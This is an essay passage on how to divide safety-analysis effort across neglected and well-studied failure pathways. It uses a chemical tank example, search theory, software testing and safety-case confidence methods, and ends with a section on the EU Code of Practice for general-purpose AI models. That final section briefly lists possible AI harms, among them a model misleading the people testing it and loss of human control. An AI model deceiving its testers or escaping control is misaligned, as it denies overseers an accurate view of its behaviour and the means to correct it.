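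At the chemical works, the engineers could store less of the liquid, move the nearest offices, or build a bund that would hold the whole contents of the tank. All of these would reduce the harm from a split even if the engineer's estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand. ONR recommends reducing the stock of a dangerous material to the minimum the process needs, as part of what it calls inherent safety.

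Such measures can create risks elsewhere. HSE warns that replacing storage with frequent road deliveries may simply transfer the danger to people along the route. If the works halved its stock and needed twice as many deliveries, the gauge would also have twice as many chances to stick, and an overfill might happen once in 50 years instead of once in 100.

The engineers can't use the size of the hazard to rank pathways that lead to the same outcome. Corrosion, a lorry hitting the tank and a falling aircraft could each release all 200 cubic metres. To decide which to study first, the engineers need some idea of likelihood, even if it is only that one pathway has a known mechanism and early signs. A regulator who ignored likelihood would also have to treat every large tank in the country as equally urgent.

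When the uncertainty is large, or the worst case could kill many people, HSE expects operators to adopt measures that seem reasonable at first sight without first settling the probability. Stripping the insulation from part of the tank would probably qualify, because it might take a few days and the engineers could then measure how much steel is left.

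## What equal depth can mean, and how to divide analysis effort

The time the engineers spend stripping insulation reduces the time they have for overfilling. Suppose they have 100 hours for the tank this year. Over the past twenty years they have spent about five hours a year on overfilling, 100 hours in all, and almost none on corrosion. If the manager tells them to analyse both pathways to equal depth, he could mean at least five things.

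### Five meanings

| What the manager makes equal | What the engineers do with the 100 hours |
|---|---|
| Hours | Spend them all on corrosion, to match the 100 that overfilling has had |
| Methods | Draw a fault tree for corrosion and look for failure rates in the site records, as they did for overfilling |
| Standard of evidence | Measure the wall, and have an outsider check both analyses |
| Residual doubt | Work on corrosion until they are as sure of its risk as of overfilling's, however long that takes |
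| Return on the next hour | Work wherever the next hour should reduce the expected loss most, and switch when the other pathway offers more |

Anyone can check equal hours from the timesheets, but hours are a poor guide to what the engineers know, as the overfilling study showed. The instruction is also ambiguous about when to start counting, and a manager who starts today would split the time 50/50.

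Using the same methods for overfilling and corrosion would waste much of the engineers' time. A fault tree suits overfilling, which needs several failures at once. Corrosion needs only rain and time, so its tree would have few branches, and the site has no record of how often the wall splits because it never has. The engineers need an ultrasonic gauge to measure the steel, but the gauge is no use for studying overfilling. They could use the same methods for both and still not remove the insulation to check the steel.

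An equal standard of evidence would have revealed that the gauge and alarm shared a float, provided the standard included an outside check. But it doesn't help engineers set priorities if the works can't afford to bring both pathways up to standard. Engineers can also meet the standard by claiming less, because a statement such as "we don't know how thick the wall is" needs very little evidence.

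Equal residual doubt is probably closest to what a reader of the safety case wants. It could mean an equal chance that each analysis is wrong, or an equal expected loss from errors. If an overfill could kill two people and a split tank 200, equal chances of error would leave a hundred times as much expected harm from errors in the corrosion analysis. The engineers could also make the doubt equal by leaving both pathways badly understood, so the manager would also have to set an acceptable level of doubt.

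Equal depth can mean that the next hour of analysis would achieve as much on one failure pathway as on any other. Pathways can then differ in the hours spent on them, the methods used and the doubt that remains. This definition is hard to apply because someone must estimate what an hour of work will achieve before anyone has done it. People who search for things at sea have the same problem and use search theory to address it.

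### The theory of optimal search

Looking for a flaw in a safety analysis is a little like searching for a lost submarine. The flaw could be in any of several places, the searchers have limited time, and they can look in the right place and still miss it. Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in a US Navy research group developed search theory during the Second World War to hunt submarines. Koopman (1957) reworked material from a confidential naval report into a journal article. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) lists later uses, including the searches for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and the submarine Scorpion in 1968.

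Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives Koopman's simplest model, in which a ship crosses an area at random and detects anything within a certain distance of its track. Each short stretch of track gives a small, independent chance of detection, so the chance of having missed the target shrinks exponentially as the track gets longer. It never reaches zero, because the ship sometimes recrosses water it has already searched. Engler considers the assumption of a random track conservative but realistic, since navigation errors make even a systematic search partly random. Engineers checking a long analysis also check some steps twice and miss others.

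For a failure pathway, the expected loss from undetected flaws after t hours of analysis is then:

W exp(−a t)

W is the expected loss from flaws before the analysis begins, and a is the detection rate. If a is 0.02 per hour, each hour removes about 2% of the remaining loss, and 35 hours remove half. This assumes that engineers fix the flaws they find. After t hours, the next hour removes about a × W exp(−a t) of expected loss, which falls as t grows.

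If the next hour is worth more on corrosion than on overfilling, the engineers should move an hour from overfilling to corrosion. They can't improve the division when the next hour is worth the same on both. A pathway gets no time if even its first hour is worth less than another hour elsewhere. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2023) describes a general version of this method from Lawrence Stone's 1975 book on search theory. The planner starts with a high required rate of return and gradually lowers it, adding effort wherever the return is high enough, until the effort runs out.

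Software engineers use almost the same formula to divide testing time among a program's modules. In *Optimal Testing Resource Allocation, and Sensitivity Analysis in Software Development*, Huang and Lyu (2005) give each module an expected number of faults, a detection rate and a weight for how much its faults matter.

### Dividing 100 hours, then 300

As an example with invented figures, suppose nobody has yet analysed either pathway. W is £100,000 for overfilling and £20,000 for corrosion, and a is 0.02 per hour for both. Because overfilling, the familiar pathway, has the larger W, time spent on corrosion, the neglected one, is harder to justify.

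| How the engineers divide the time | 100 hours: overfilling / corrosion | Loss left | 300 hours: overfilling / corrosion | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 / 50 | 44.1 | 150 / 150 | 6.0 |
| In proportion to W | 83.3 / 16.7 | 33.2 | 250 / 50 | 8.0 |
| Everything on overfilling | 100 / 0 | 33.5 | 300 / 0 | 20.2 |
| Best division | 90.2 / 9.8 | 32.9 | 190.2 / 109.8 | 4.5 |

The best division is for the engineers to work only on overfilling until its remaining loss has fallen from 100 to 20, which takes ln(100 ÷ 20) ÷ 0.02 = 80.5 hours. They then split the other 19.5 hours evenly, because an hour now reduces the remaining loss by the same amount on either pathway.

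With only 100 hours, ignoring corrosion altogether leaves a loss of 33.5, barely more than the lowest possible loss. If its figures are right, a team with little time can therefore neglect a pathway with almost no added loss. With 300 hours, ignoring corrosion leaves more than four times the loss of the best division of hours.

Dividing the time in proportion to W is one simple reading of the graded approach. It works well when there are 100 hours to divide, but equal shares do better when there are more than about 240. In the 300-hour plan, proportional shares give overfilling 250 hours. At that point, another hour on overfilling is worth only about £13, while another hour on corrosion would be worth about £147. A pathway with five times the loss at stake deserves more time, but seldom five times as much, because analysts find the easy flaws first.

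The works has already spent 100 hours on overfilling. If those hours were as productive as the formula assumes, overfilling has a remaining loss of 13.5, and the next hour on it is worth 0.27, or £270, while the first hour on corrosion is worth 0.40, or £400. Corrosion should therefore get the next 19.5 hours, and then the two pathways should share the time equally. Of this year's 100 hours, about 60 would go to corrosion and 40 to overfilling.

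The same approach can help decide when to stop. Iida (1984) analyses a search in which each location has its own reward and each unit of search time has a cost. If an engineer costs £100 an hour, the works should stop once another hour on either pathway is worth less than £100, which happens after a total of about 150 hours on overfilling and 69 on corrosion.

In every best division above, the two pathways end with the same remaining loss, for example 16.4 each after 100 hours. When the detection rates are equal, equal return and equal residual doubt, measured as expected loss, are the same. Richardson similarly reports that, for some searches with exponential detection, the plan most likely to find the target also leaves the remaining uncertainty most evenly spread if the search fails. Lecture slides from Colorado State University show a similar result for software. If each module runs for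 a share of the time proportional to its size, the cheapest test plan leaves every module with the same failure rate.

Equal hours are best in a narrower case. Hong (2026) proves in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* that searching every location equally is optimal if all locations are equally likely to hold the target and equally easy to search.

### When some flaws are harder to find

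Engineers have usually developed better methods for familiar pathways. Suppose the detection rate for corrosion is only 0.002 an hour because nobody at the works knows how to inspect a wall under insulation. The first hour on corrosion is worth £40 instead of £400. With 300 hours, the best division is 205 for overfilling and 95 for corrosion. This leaves a loss of £1,700 on overfilling and £16,500 on corrosion, so equal return now leaves about ten times as much loss on the neglected pathway.

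Hou, Kuo and Chang's *Efficient Allocation of Testing Resources for Software Module Testing* gives an extreme example with assumed figures. A program has five modules with 200 remaining faults between them, and the testers have 20,000 hours. Dividing the hours equally leaves 128 faults, dividing them in proportion to each module's faults leaves 125, and the best division leaves 115. The best division gives no time to a module with 30 of the faults, because the testers could expect to find at most 0.3% of them. When Hou and colleagues set the testers' skill to the same low level in every module, the three divisions gave almost the same result, and equal shares had the advantage of being simpler.

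That seems a poor reason to leave a dangerous pathway alone. *Search with Improvements of Detection Rates (1987)* considers a searcher who can also spend effort on getting better at searching. Suppose the engineers at the works could spend ten hours learning to use an ultrasonic gauge, which would raise the detection rate for corrosion from 0.002 to 0.02. With 300 hours in total, learning the method would reduce the remaining loss from 18.2 to 4.9. With only 100 hours, it would increase the loss from 33.5 to 36.4, because the ten hours would come out of work on overfilling. A works that plans one year at a time could decide every year that learning the method isn't worthwhile.

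The formula also assumes that the first hour is the most productive. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (De Guenin, 1961) extended Koopman's theory because the exponential assumption has drawbacks outside many military searches. Suppose the engineers need eight hours to put up scaffolding and remove insulation before they can see any steel. If they judged the work one hour at a time, they would never start on corrosion. They should compare whole blocks of work instead. With the original rate of 0.02 and 100 hours already spent on overfilling, a 20-hour block is worth slightly more if spent on overfilling, but a 30-hour block is worth more if spent on corrosion.

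Searchers can also be wrong about how well their method works. Air France flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Two ships listened for the flight recorders' underwater beacons for 31 days and heard nothing, and two later sonar searches concentrated on other areas. The French investigators asked Stone, Keller and colleagues to review the evidence. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) reports their estimate that the ships had a 77% chance of detecting a beacon within range. They also drew a second map of the wreck's likely location, which assumed that both beacons had failed. In April 2011, a week into a new search, a team found the wreck in an area the ships had already covered. The beacon that investigators recovered and tested gave no signal, even with a charged battery.

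If searchers think a wreck is equally likely to be inside or outside an area, an unsuccessful search with a 77% detection rate reduces the chance that it is inside from 50% to 19%. If the wreck's beacons are silent, the chance should stay at 50%. Welsh (2014), in a discussion of the AF 447 paper, points out that the team would not have found the wreck if they had treated the covered area as cleared. Stone and colleagues say that detection estimates based on manufacturers' specifications and operators' opinions tend to be optimistic.

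The works could make the same mistake about its 100 hours on overfilling. No amount of testing the alarm on its own could reveal the shared float. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the engineers' methods can't find the flaws in the overfilling analysis at all. The remaining loss is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 13.5 = 30.8 instead of 13.5. Another hour with the old methods is worth £220, but an hour from an outsider with a different method and a detection rate of 0.02 could be worth about £620, more than the £400 for corrosion. The next hour may therefore be best spent on the well-studied pathway, provided someone else does the work in a different way.

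### When nobody knows W

The figure of 20 for corrosion was a guess. Hong (2023) shows that the usual "optimal" search is optimal only given the planner's beliefs about where the target is. Under mild conditions, different beliefs would have given a better chance of finding it at every moment, but the planner would need to know the target's location to choose them. Hong (2026) argues that no plan can guarantee the best true chance throughout the search. The true chance still approaches certainty if the search goes on long enough.

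Suppose W for corrosion is really 200, but the engineers still believe it is 20 and spend 90.2 of their first 100 hours on overfilling and 9.8 on corrosion. Their split leaves a loss of 181, while equal shares would have left 110, close to the best possible 104. If W really is 20, equal shares leave 44.1 instead of 32.9. Equal shares therefore act as insurance, adding about 11 to the loss when the engineers' estimate is right and reducing it by 71 when the estimate is ten times too low.

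The engineers can usually do better than equal shares by averaging W over the values they think it could have, which works because the loss is proportional to W. If they think there is a 90% chance that W is 20 and a 10% chance that it is 200, the average is 38, and corrosion gets 26 of the 100 hours instead of 10. They still have to estimate the 10% chance, and they have little to base it on when nobody has studied the pathway.

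Small errors in W matter less. In one of Huang and Lyu's examples, raising the expected number of faults in a module by 40% increased its best testing time by only 12%. At the works, each doubling of W for corrosion moves about 17 hours to it, as long as both pathways get some time. That is a large change in a 100-hour plan but a small one in a 1,000-hour plan. An estimate for a neglected pathway could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, though, and a factor of ten would move about 58 hours.

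The first few hours on corrosion may also help the engineer estimate W, a benefit which the formula doesn't include. Engler recounts Koopman's finding that a searcher in the two-region model gains nothing by waiting to see whether the first part of the search fails before planning the rest, since the total effort in each region is the same either way. This no longer holds if the search changes the searcher's estimate of W. An engineer who removes one panel might find sound steel and lower the estimate, or find deep pits and raise it tenfold. A short inspection before dividing most of the hours could therefore be worth more than the £400 an hour in the example. But one sound panel wouldn't show that the rest of the wall is sound, because corrosion can be patchy.

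### Shared flaws and missing pathways

Huang and Lyu assume that testers examine each module separately, immediately fix every fault they find, and never introduce new ones. Safety engineers can't rely on any of these assumptions.

The analyses of both pathways at the tank might use the same computer model of how vapour spreads. Suppose flaws in that model account for 30 of the 100 for overfilling and 10 of the 20 for corrosion. The first hour spent checking the model is worth 0.02 × 40 = 0.80, or £800, because a correction improves both analyses. The first hour spent on the rest of the corrosion analysis is worth £200. The engineers should treat the shared model as a separate item, or they will undervalue work on it.

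A flaw can also appear after the analysis is finished. If a new supplier's tankers pump faster, some of the old overfilling analysis no longer applies, and the remaining loss from overfilling rises again. The hours spent don't change, so a manager who compares hours would see no reason to reopen the analysis.

The pathways missing from the list are the hardest to fit into the formula. Stone and colleagues could assume that the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position, because the plane couldn't have flown farther. Engineers have no comparable limit that would let them assume a list of pathways is complete.

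The engineers could add an item for "pathways we haven't thought of" and give it some hours. Suppose they guess that its W is 15, with the usual detection rate of 0.02. Overfilling and corrosion would then take up the first 109 hours, so a 100-hour plan would include no search for new pathways. But in the experiment with the car that won't start, one group of students gave unlisted causes less than a third of the share they should have. If the engineers underestimate to a similar degree, W is really nearer 50, and the search for new pathways should begin after about 35 hours on overfilling, well before any work on corrosion. The experiment can't supply the right figure for a chemical works, but it gives the manager a reason to reserve some hours for that search in advance, even if the team estimates that it isn't worth any.

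## The argument for equal depth and the objections to it

Reserving a few hours to search for unlisted pathways is a modest step. Analysing corrosion as deeply as overfilling is a larger one, and a defender of equal depth could argue for it from four premises:

1. A system is safe only if every serious failure pathway is acceptable.
2. The total doubt about its safety therefore comes mostly from the least-supported pathway.
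3. Little analysis of a pathway is not evidence that its risk is low.
4. Further analysis would reduce the doubt at a bearable cost.

The defender of equal depth concludes that engineers should work on the least-supported pathway until its support matches that of the others. This is an argument for equal residual doubt about each pathway, so the hours spent and the methods used can still differ.

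### Listing every serious pathway

Nobody can finish a list of failure pathways. Rainwater could thin the north side of the tank or the south side, a contractor could wash the wall with the wrong acid, and an aircraft could crash into the tank. If the works listed 500 pathways and gave each the 100 hours it has spent on overfilling, it would need 50,000 hours, or about 30 years of one engineer's time. Under equal depth, an engineer could also double the time given to corrosion by listing it as two pathways.

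Restricting the list to serious pathways and grouping similar ones both shorten it, since one set of measurements could cover both sides of the tank. The engineers still need a rule for when to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, offer one as part of Assurance 2.0, their stricter method for building safety cases. They want confidence in the main claim to be "indefeasible", meaning that the engineers have considered every credible doubt and are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. The engineers could then treat the north and south sides as one pathway, unless the difference might affect whether the tank stays in use.

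They would also have to defend the list itself. In Assurance 2.0, engineers who divide "the tank is safe" into one claim per hazard must add a side-claim that they have identified all the hazards and considered them singly and in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that diligent use of a well-accepted hazard analysis method might support this side-claim. That looks optimistic given the ammonia benchmark, in which the teams' lists differed. Every team did find the most severe scenarios, so a side-claim limited to those may be easier to defend.

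The premise is also incomplete, because pathways that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable total risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of "minor" residual risks, each below the threshold for concern. Ten such risks might be tolerable when a hundred would not be.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the tank has ten serious pathways. The engineers have 0.1% doubt that each of the nine well-studied pathways is acceptable, and 10% doubt about corrosion. The tank is safe only if all ten are acceptable. The chance that at least one isn't can be no higher than the sum of the doubts:

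9 × 0.1% + 10% = 10.9%

The doubt in the main claim can't be lower than 10% either, because corrosion alone could make the claim false. Bloomfield and Rushby use the sum of the doubts as a cautious estimate. Their less cautious method multiplies the confidences, which here gives 0.999⁹ × 0.9 = 0.892, or a doubt of 10.8%.

| What the engineers do | Highest total doubt |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 10.9% |
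| Perfect the nine well-studied analyses | 10.0% |
| Halve the doubt about corrosion | 5.9% |
| Reduce the doubt about corrosion to 1% | 1.9% |
| Delete corrosion from the safety case | 0.9% |

Perfecting nine analyses removes less than one percentage point of doubt, and a single inspection of the wall might remove five.

The engineers get the best figure of all by deleting corrosion, because removing any branch of an argument raises the calculated confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby warn about this effect, but reply that unless the branch was redundant, the remaining argument no longer proves the main claim and the engineers have to repair it. At the tank, they should count the doubt about corrosion under the side-claim that the list is complete. An engineer who knew about the deletion would assign that side-claim at least 10% doubt, but one who had never thought of corrosion might assign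 it 0.1% and believe the total.

The premise can also be false when the list is long, because the least-supported pathway dominates only if its doubt exceeds the combined doubt of all the others. Two hundred well-studied pathways with 0.1% doubt each can together contribute up to 20%, twice as much as corrosion.

The 10% is also a guess. If the engineers had guessed 0.5%, the total would be 1.4%, and most of it would come from the nine well-studied pathways. Bloomfield and Rushby say the absolute values of such figures mean little and recommend using the figures to compare parts of an argument and decide where to spend effort. They also report a study by Graydon and Holloway, which examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and found that all of them could give implausible results. Comparing parts of an argument this way is least reliable for neglected pathways,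 because nobody has a good basis for their figures.

Some pathways need very little analysis to remove nearly all the doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of whether a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. The core doesn't contain enough fissile material to do so, and they consider this fact a much stronger argument than a long calculation showing that such an explosion is improbable. A defender of equal depth can accept this, because a pathway with a strong short argument is already well supported.

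Bounding analysis gives a similarly short argument about the consequences of a split in the tank, but that argument is enough only when the worst case is acceptable. If losing the tank's whole contents could kill 200 people, the engineers still need to know how likely that is.

### What an empty entry shows

Evidence supports a claim if it would be more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. One of the measures that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comes from the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

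log [P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)]

Suppose a safety case claims that the tank wall is sound because nobody has reported thin steel. While insulation covers the wall, nobody would report thin steel even if the wall were dangerously thin. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, its logarithm is zero, and the lack of reports does not support the claim. Now suppose the engineers strip ten panels and find good steel. If this result had a 95% chance with a sound wall and a 20% chance with a dangerously thin one, the ratio would be 4.75, and an engineer who was 50% confident that the wall was sound would become 83% confident.

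The tank's service record is also weaker evidence than it seems. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about a 50% chance of running for the same time again, if nothing else is known about it. Thirty years without a split would give about an even chance of another thirty, and corrosion gets worse with age.

A critic could reply that lack of analysis is sometimes evidence of low risk, because competent engineers study what worries them. Suppose that 10 of 100 pathways are dangerous, and that the engineers study nine of those but only half of the 90 harmless ones. Only one of the 46 unstudied pathways is then dangerous, or about 2%, compared with 10% for the whole list.

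This works only if the engineers noticed each pathway and had some sense of its danger. If they skipped pathways because the data were poor or the job belonged to another department, those pathways could be as dangerous as the rest. The premise is therefore sound for neglected pathways as defined here, but not for every pathway with a short entry. A reader can tell the two kinds apart only if the engineers wrote down why they stopped their analysis.

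Neglect isn't evidence of high risk either. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post to a system safety mailing list, points out that some systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though their safety arguments have many gaps.

### Confirmation bias in safety cases

Nancy Leveson of MIT is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe, and her criticism starts from that one-sided purpose. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her criticism as being that people who start by presuming a system is safe enough look for evidence that supports this conclusion and tend to ignore evidence against it.

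This bias could create neglected pathways as well as hide them. An engineer who needs support for a safety claim has a reason to run another year of alarm tests, which will probably pass, and little reason to remove insulation and risk finding a problem. By Good's measure, the alarm tests provide no evidence against the shared-float pathway, because the alarm would have passed them either way.

Leveson prefers rules that tell developers what to do. In a 2014 mailing-list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argued that a required process isn't subject to confirmation bias, because nobody chooses what to show the regulator. This could work well for the tank, since a rule requiring regular wall measurements on insulated tanks would get the steel checked even if nobody at the works suspected a problem. The remedy is less convincing where the process depends on judgement, as Boeing's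 did when its engineers rated the severity of an MCAS failure. A fixed list of checks also can't cover a pathway that its writers didn't know about.

Leveson's claim about results is harder to support. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, and calls it bold. Offshore drilling is dangerous under any regulator, so comparing industries can't show that safety cases caused the difference.

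In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying researchers have shown that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. If he is right, engineers need a procedure that makes them look for reasons the tank might be unsafe, because telling them to be open-minded about corrosion won't be enough.

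### Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

Defeaters can provide such a procedure. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) advises developers to raise doubts about their own argument and investigate them vigorously. In the software it describes, an engineer can attach a doubt to any claim, piece of evidence or step of reasoning, even a doubt as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until someone resolves the doubt, the software treats the affected claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the main one, as unsupported.

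One of their examples is a doubt about whether a list of cases is complete. The fitter who mentioned damp insulation could have attached the same doubt to the tank's list of pathways. The engineers would then have had to measure the wall, change the tank or the argument, or explicitly accept the doubt before finishing the safety case.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim may be false, such as the wall already being too thin. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a badly calibrated thickness gauge. An undercutting defeater, such as the shared float, is a fault in the reasoning.

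Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein made defeaters the basis of a method called eliminative argumentation. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that a scientific theory could be established by refuting every reason it might be false. With this method, the engineers at the works would start from the claim "the tank is unsafe", list every reason to believe it, and try to refute each one. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a paper by Millet and colleagues, on the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, that reports the method's successful use on real systems.

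An ordinary safety case can look complete without mentioning corrosion, but in eliminative argumentation, corrosion counts against the tank from the moment someone lists it until someone refutes it. Someone still has to list it, and Bloomfield and colleagues leave the systematic search for defeaters to separate work, comparing that search to hazard analysis. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests some places to start looking, including untreated hazards and the authors' personal bias.

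The practice is also uneven. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports growing calls for a standard approach, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) found that engineers still described defeaters inconsistently and that reviewers struggled to check them.

Engineers who must resolve every doubt don't have to spend equal time on each. They could refute one in a sentence and spend a month on the next. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a way to decide which doubts, or defeaters, to tackle first, because safety teams at AI developers work under time pressure and their systems change quickly.

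### When more analysis doesn't help

The first study of a neglected pathway can add much more confidence than another study of a familiar one. Bloomfield and Rushby give experts a scale on which "neutral" means 50% confidence, "confident" 90%, "very confident" 99% and "certain" 100%. They also use a measure from the economist John Maynard Keynes, the logarithm of the ratio of confidence after seeing the evidence to confidence before. Moving from neutral to confident scores 0.26, while moving from very confident to certain scores 0.004, about a sixtieth as much. Bloomfield and Rushby call even 0.26 lukewarm, so the wall would probably need more than one inspection.

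Some doubts would take far too long to remove this way. To show by testing alone that an aircraft system fails no more than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to test it for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Other evidence can help. If engineers have good reason to be 95% confident that the system contains no critical faults, a failure-free test supports a prediction covering a period about ten times as long as the test. Engineers usually lack that earlier evidence for a neglected pathway, so deeper analysis may have to start with design records and basic measurements.

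Analysis can also do harm by producing false precision. Suppose the engineers spend a month on a corrosion model and report a 0.00013% chance of a split each year. The real doubt about whether the wall is acceptable has fallen only from 10% to 8%, because they still haven't measured the steel. But the manager now thinks it is 1%, so he leaves open the offices beside the tank, which he might have closed before the study. *Probative Blindness* uses its title phrase for safety work that raises confidence more than the underlying knowledge justifies, and warns that such work can hide problems. The remedy is to report a range, say which measurements are missing, and let an outsider challenge the model, rather than spend more hours on the same model and make the false figure more persuasive.

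Longer documents can mislead in a similar way. In a speech about the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that safety cases were generally "big fat, glossy" documents by consultants, and said they created a culture of "paper safety" and a false sense of security. If the works added 100 pages on corrosion and 100 on every other neglected pathway, the manager might not read any of them. But deeper analysis doesn't have to produce a longer summary. Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators of a large safety case to write a short statement of why the system is safe and under what conditions. The engineers could put the corrosion result in three lines near the front and keep the measurements in a file.

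The cost objection is hardest to answer when engineers already know that another pathway is dangerous. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate safety arguments and little of it making the system safe. Habli and colleagues think the money for safety cases probably comes out of other safety work.

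With the shared float, the expected loss from overfilling the tank is 0.02 deaths a year. On the engineers' original figures, a separate sensor for the alarm would reduce that to 0.0002, so they should fit one before they begin a long study of anything else. A defender of equal depth could reply that the sensor would come out of a repair budget and the corrosion study out of an analysis budget, but the same few engineers may have to do both jobs. The objection to equal depth doesn't justify leaving the insulation on after they have fitted the sensor, or refusing to spend a day looking underneath it first if the wall might be close to splitting.

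### Four rules for the corrosion pathway

The objections defeat the demand for equal hours on every pathway, but four rules survive in some form. They would require different things of the engineers at the works:

| Rule | What the engineers must do about corrosion |
|---|---|
| Strict equality | Reduce the doubt to 0.1%, as for the well-studied pathways |
| A minimum depth for every pathway | Trace the steps to a release, limit the consequences, measure some steel and ask an outsider to check |
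| An equal duty to justify the depth chosen | Explain in writing why they can stop, or continue |
| Pure proportionality | Spend time according to the estimated risk |

Under strict equality, the engineers would probably have to strip the whole tank and pay for a second, independent survey. That could be reasonable if corrosion and overfilling had similar consequences and were equally easy to study. The same effort would be absurd for the gasket that drips a few millilitres a month, so the rule makes sense only for serious pathways with similar consequences, and even for those the engineers may be unable to reach 0.1%.

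A minimum depth would have caught the corrosion early, because the analysis of it stopped at "the steel gets thinner". Bloomfield and Rushby take a similar approach to whole systems. They expect basic quality procedures and configuration management (records of exactly which version the evidence describes) before anyone trusts a system at all, and much more rigour for dangerous systems than for home fridges. The minimum is hard to set. One hour for each of 500 pathways would use five years of the works' 100-hour annual budget. If the engineers first combined the pathways into 40 groups, an hour each would leave 60 hours for those that looked worrying. They might spend an unnecessary hour on the gasket group, but that seems a small loss if the minimum also finds one bad wall.

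An equal duty to justify avoids that waste. The engineer who wrote two lines about the gasket has met it, because the quantity is harmless even if her estimate is several times too low. Bloomfield and Rushby ask engineers to show, for every residual doubt, that the chance of having misjudged it, combined with its worst consequences, falls below a threshold for concern. The engineers would need to show this for corrosion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they are wrong to call the wall sound, that a bad wall has a 1 in 100 chance of splitting each year, and that a split kills 200 people. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.01 × 200 = 0.2 deaths a year, ten times the loss from overfilling. They can't justify stopping, so they have to inspect the wall or reduce the danger in some other way.

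The duty's effectiveness depends on the person who reads the justifications. Engineers could enter "no history of leaks" for corrosion, much as "improbable" was entered for the Nimrod's fuel leaks. A reviewer could reject such an answer more easily if the works also required a minimum depth, because the engineers would then have to attach a measurement. ONR's draft principles already come close to this duty to justify for the faults that operators exclude.

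Pure proportionality gives the least stable answer for a neglected pathway. If the engineers have no estimate for corrosion, they may spend no time on it. If they use the afternoon's estimate of one split in a million years, the expected loss is 0.0002 deaths a year, and they spend one hour on corrosion for every 100 on overfilling. If the manager allows for a 1 in 10 chance that the estimate is seriously flawed, the risk of a split rises to about 1 in 1,000 a year and the expected loss to about 0.2 deaths a year. They then spend ten hours on corrosion for every one on overfilling, so the manager's doubt about the estimate changes the ratio by a factor of 1,000.

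Proportionality works better once the engineers have measured some steel and have a usable estimate. A sensible order would be to give every serious group of pathways a small minimum of analysis, require a written reason wherever the analysis stops, and allocate the remaining hours according to what they are likely to achieve. These steps don't help with a pathway that nobody has listed, so the engineers would also have to justify how they searched and who took part, and state whether anyone consulted the fitter.

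## What AI developers are required to analyse, and what they commit to

A frontier AI model might help someone build a weapon, break into a power company's network, reject job applicants because of their names, or mislead the people testing it. Legislators and AI companies have written rules about which of these risks to analyse. Some rules call for deeper analysis of larger risks. Others base the depth on whether a risk is on a list, so an unlisted risk may get no analysis.

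### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed rules are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*). Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the EU AI Act obligations that have applied since August 2025. The chapter is for models with "systemic risk". According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), this meant models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, which included every frontier model at the time.

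The chapter's opening principles follow the graded approach. Signatories should match their scrutiny, and especially the detail of their reports, to the size of the risk. They should also take precautions where the science doesn't yet allow a complete assessment.

A signatory must fully analyse four risks, however small it thinks they are: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which means distorting what large groups or powerful people believe and do.

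The signatory has to search for any other risks itself. It starts from five broad types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include risks to mental health, privacy and the environment, and from the concentration of power. The signatory keeps the risks that are specific to the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

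| Step | The four listed risks | Any other risk |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the analysis | Automatic | The signatory has to find the risk and judge that it is systemic |
| Scenarios, tests, modelling, estimates and monitoring | Required | Required once the signatory has identified the risk |
| Deciding whether the risk is acceptable | Measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached | The same, or other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk |

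The list therefore matters most when a signatory is identifying risks. If it identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it has to trace the pathways to harm and estimate their probability and severity, as it would for a biological weapon. But it could instead decide that discrimination isn't specific to advanced models, since much simpler software discriminates too, and analyse it no further. It must describe to the EU's AI Office how it searched for risks, but the reporting rules don't expressly require it to explain why it rejected each one. ONR, by contrast, expects nuclear operators to justify what they screen out.

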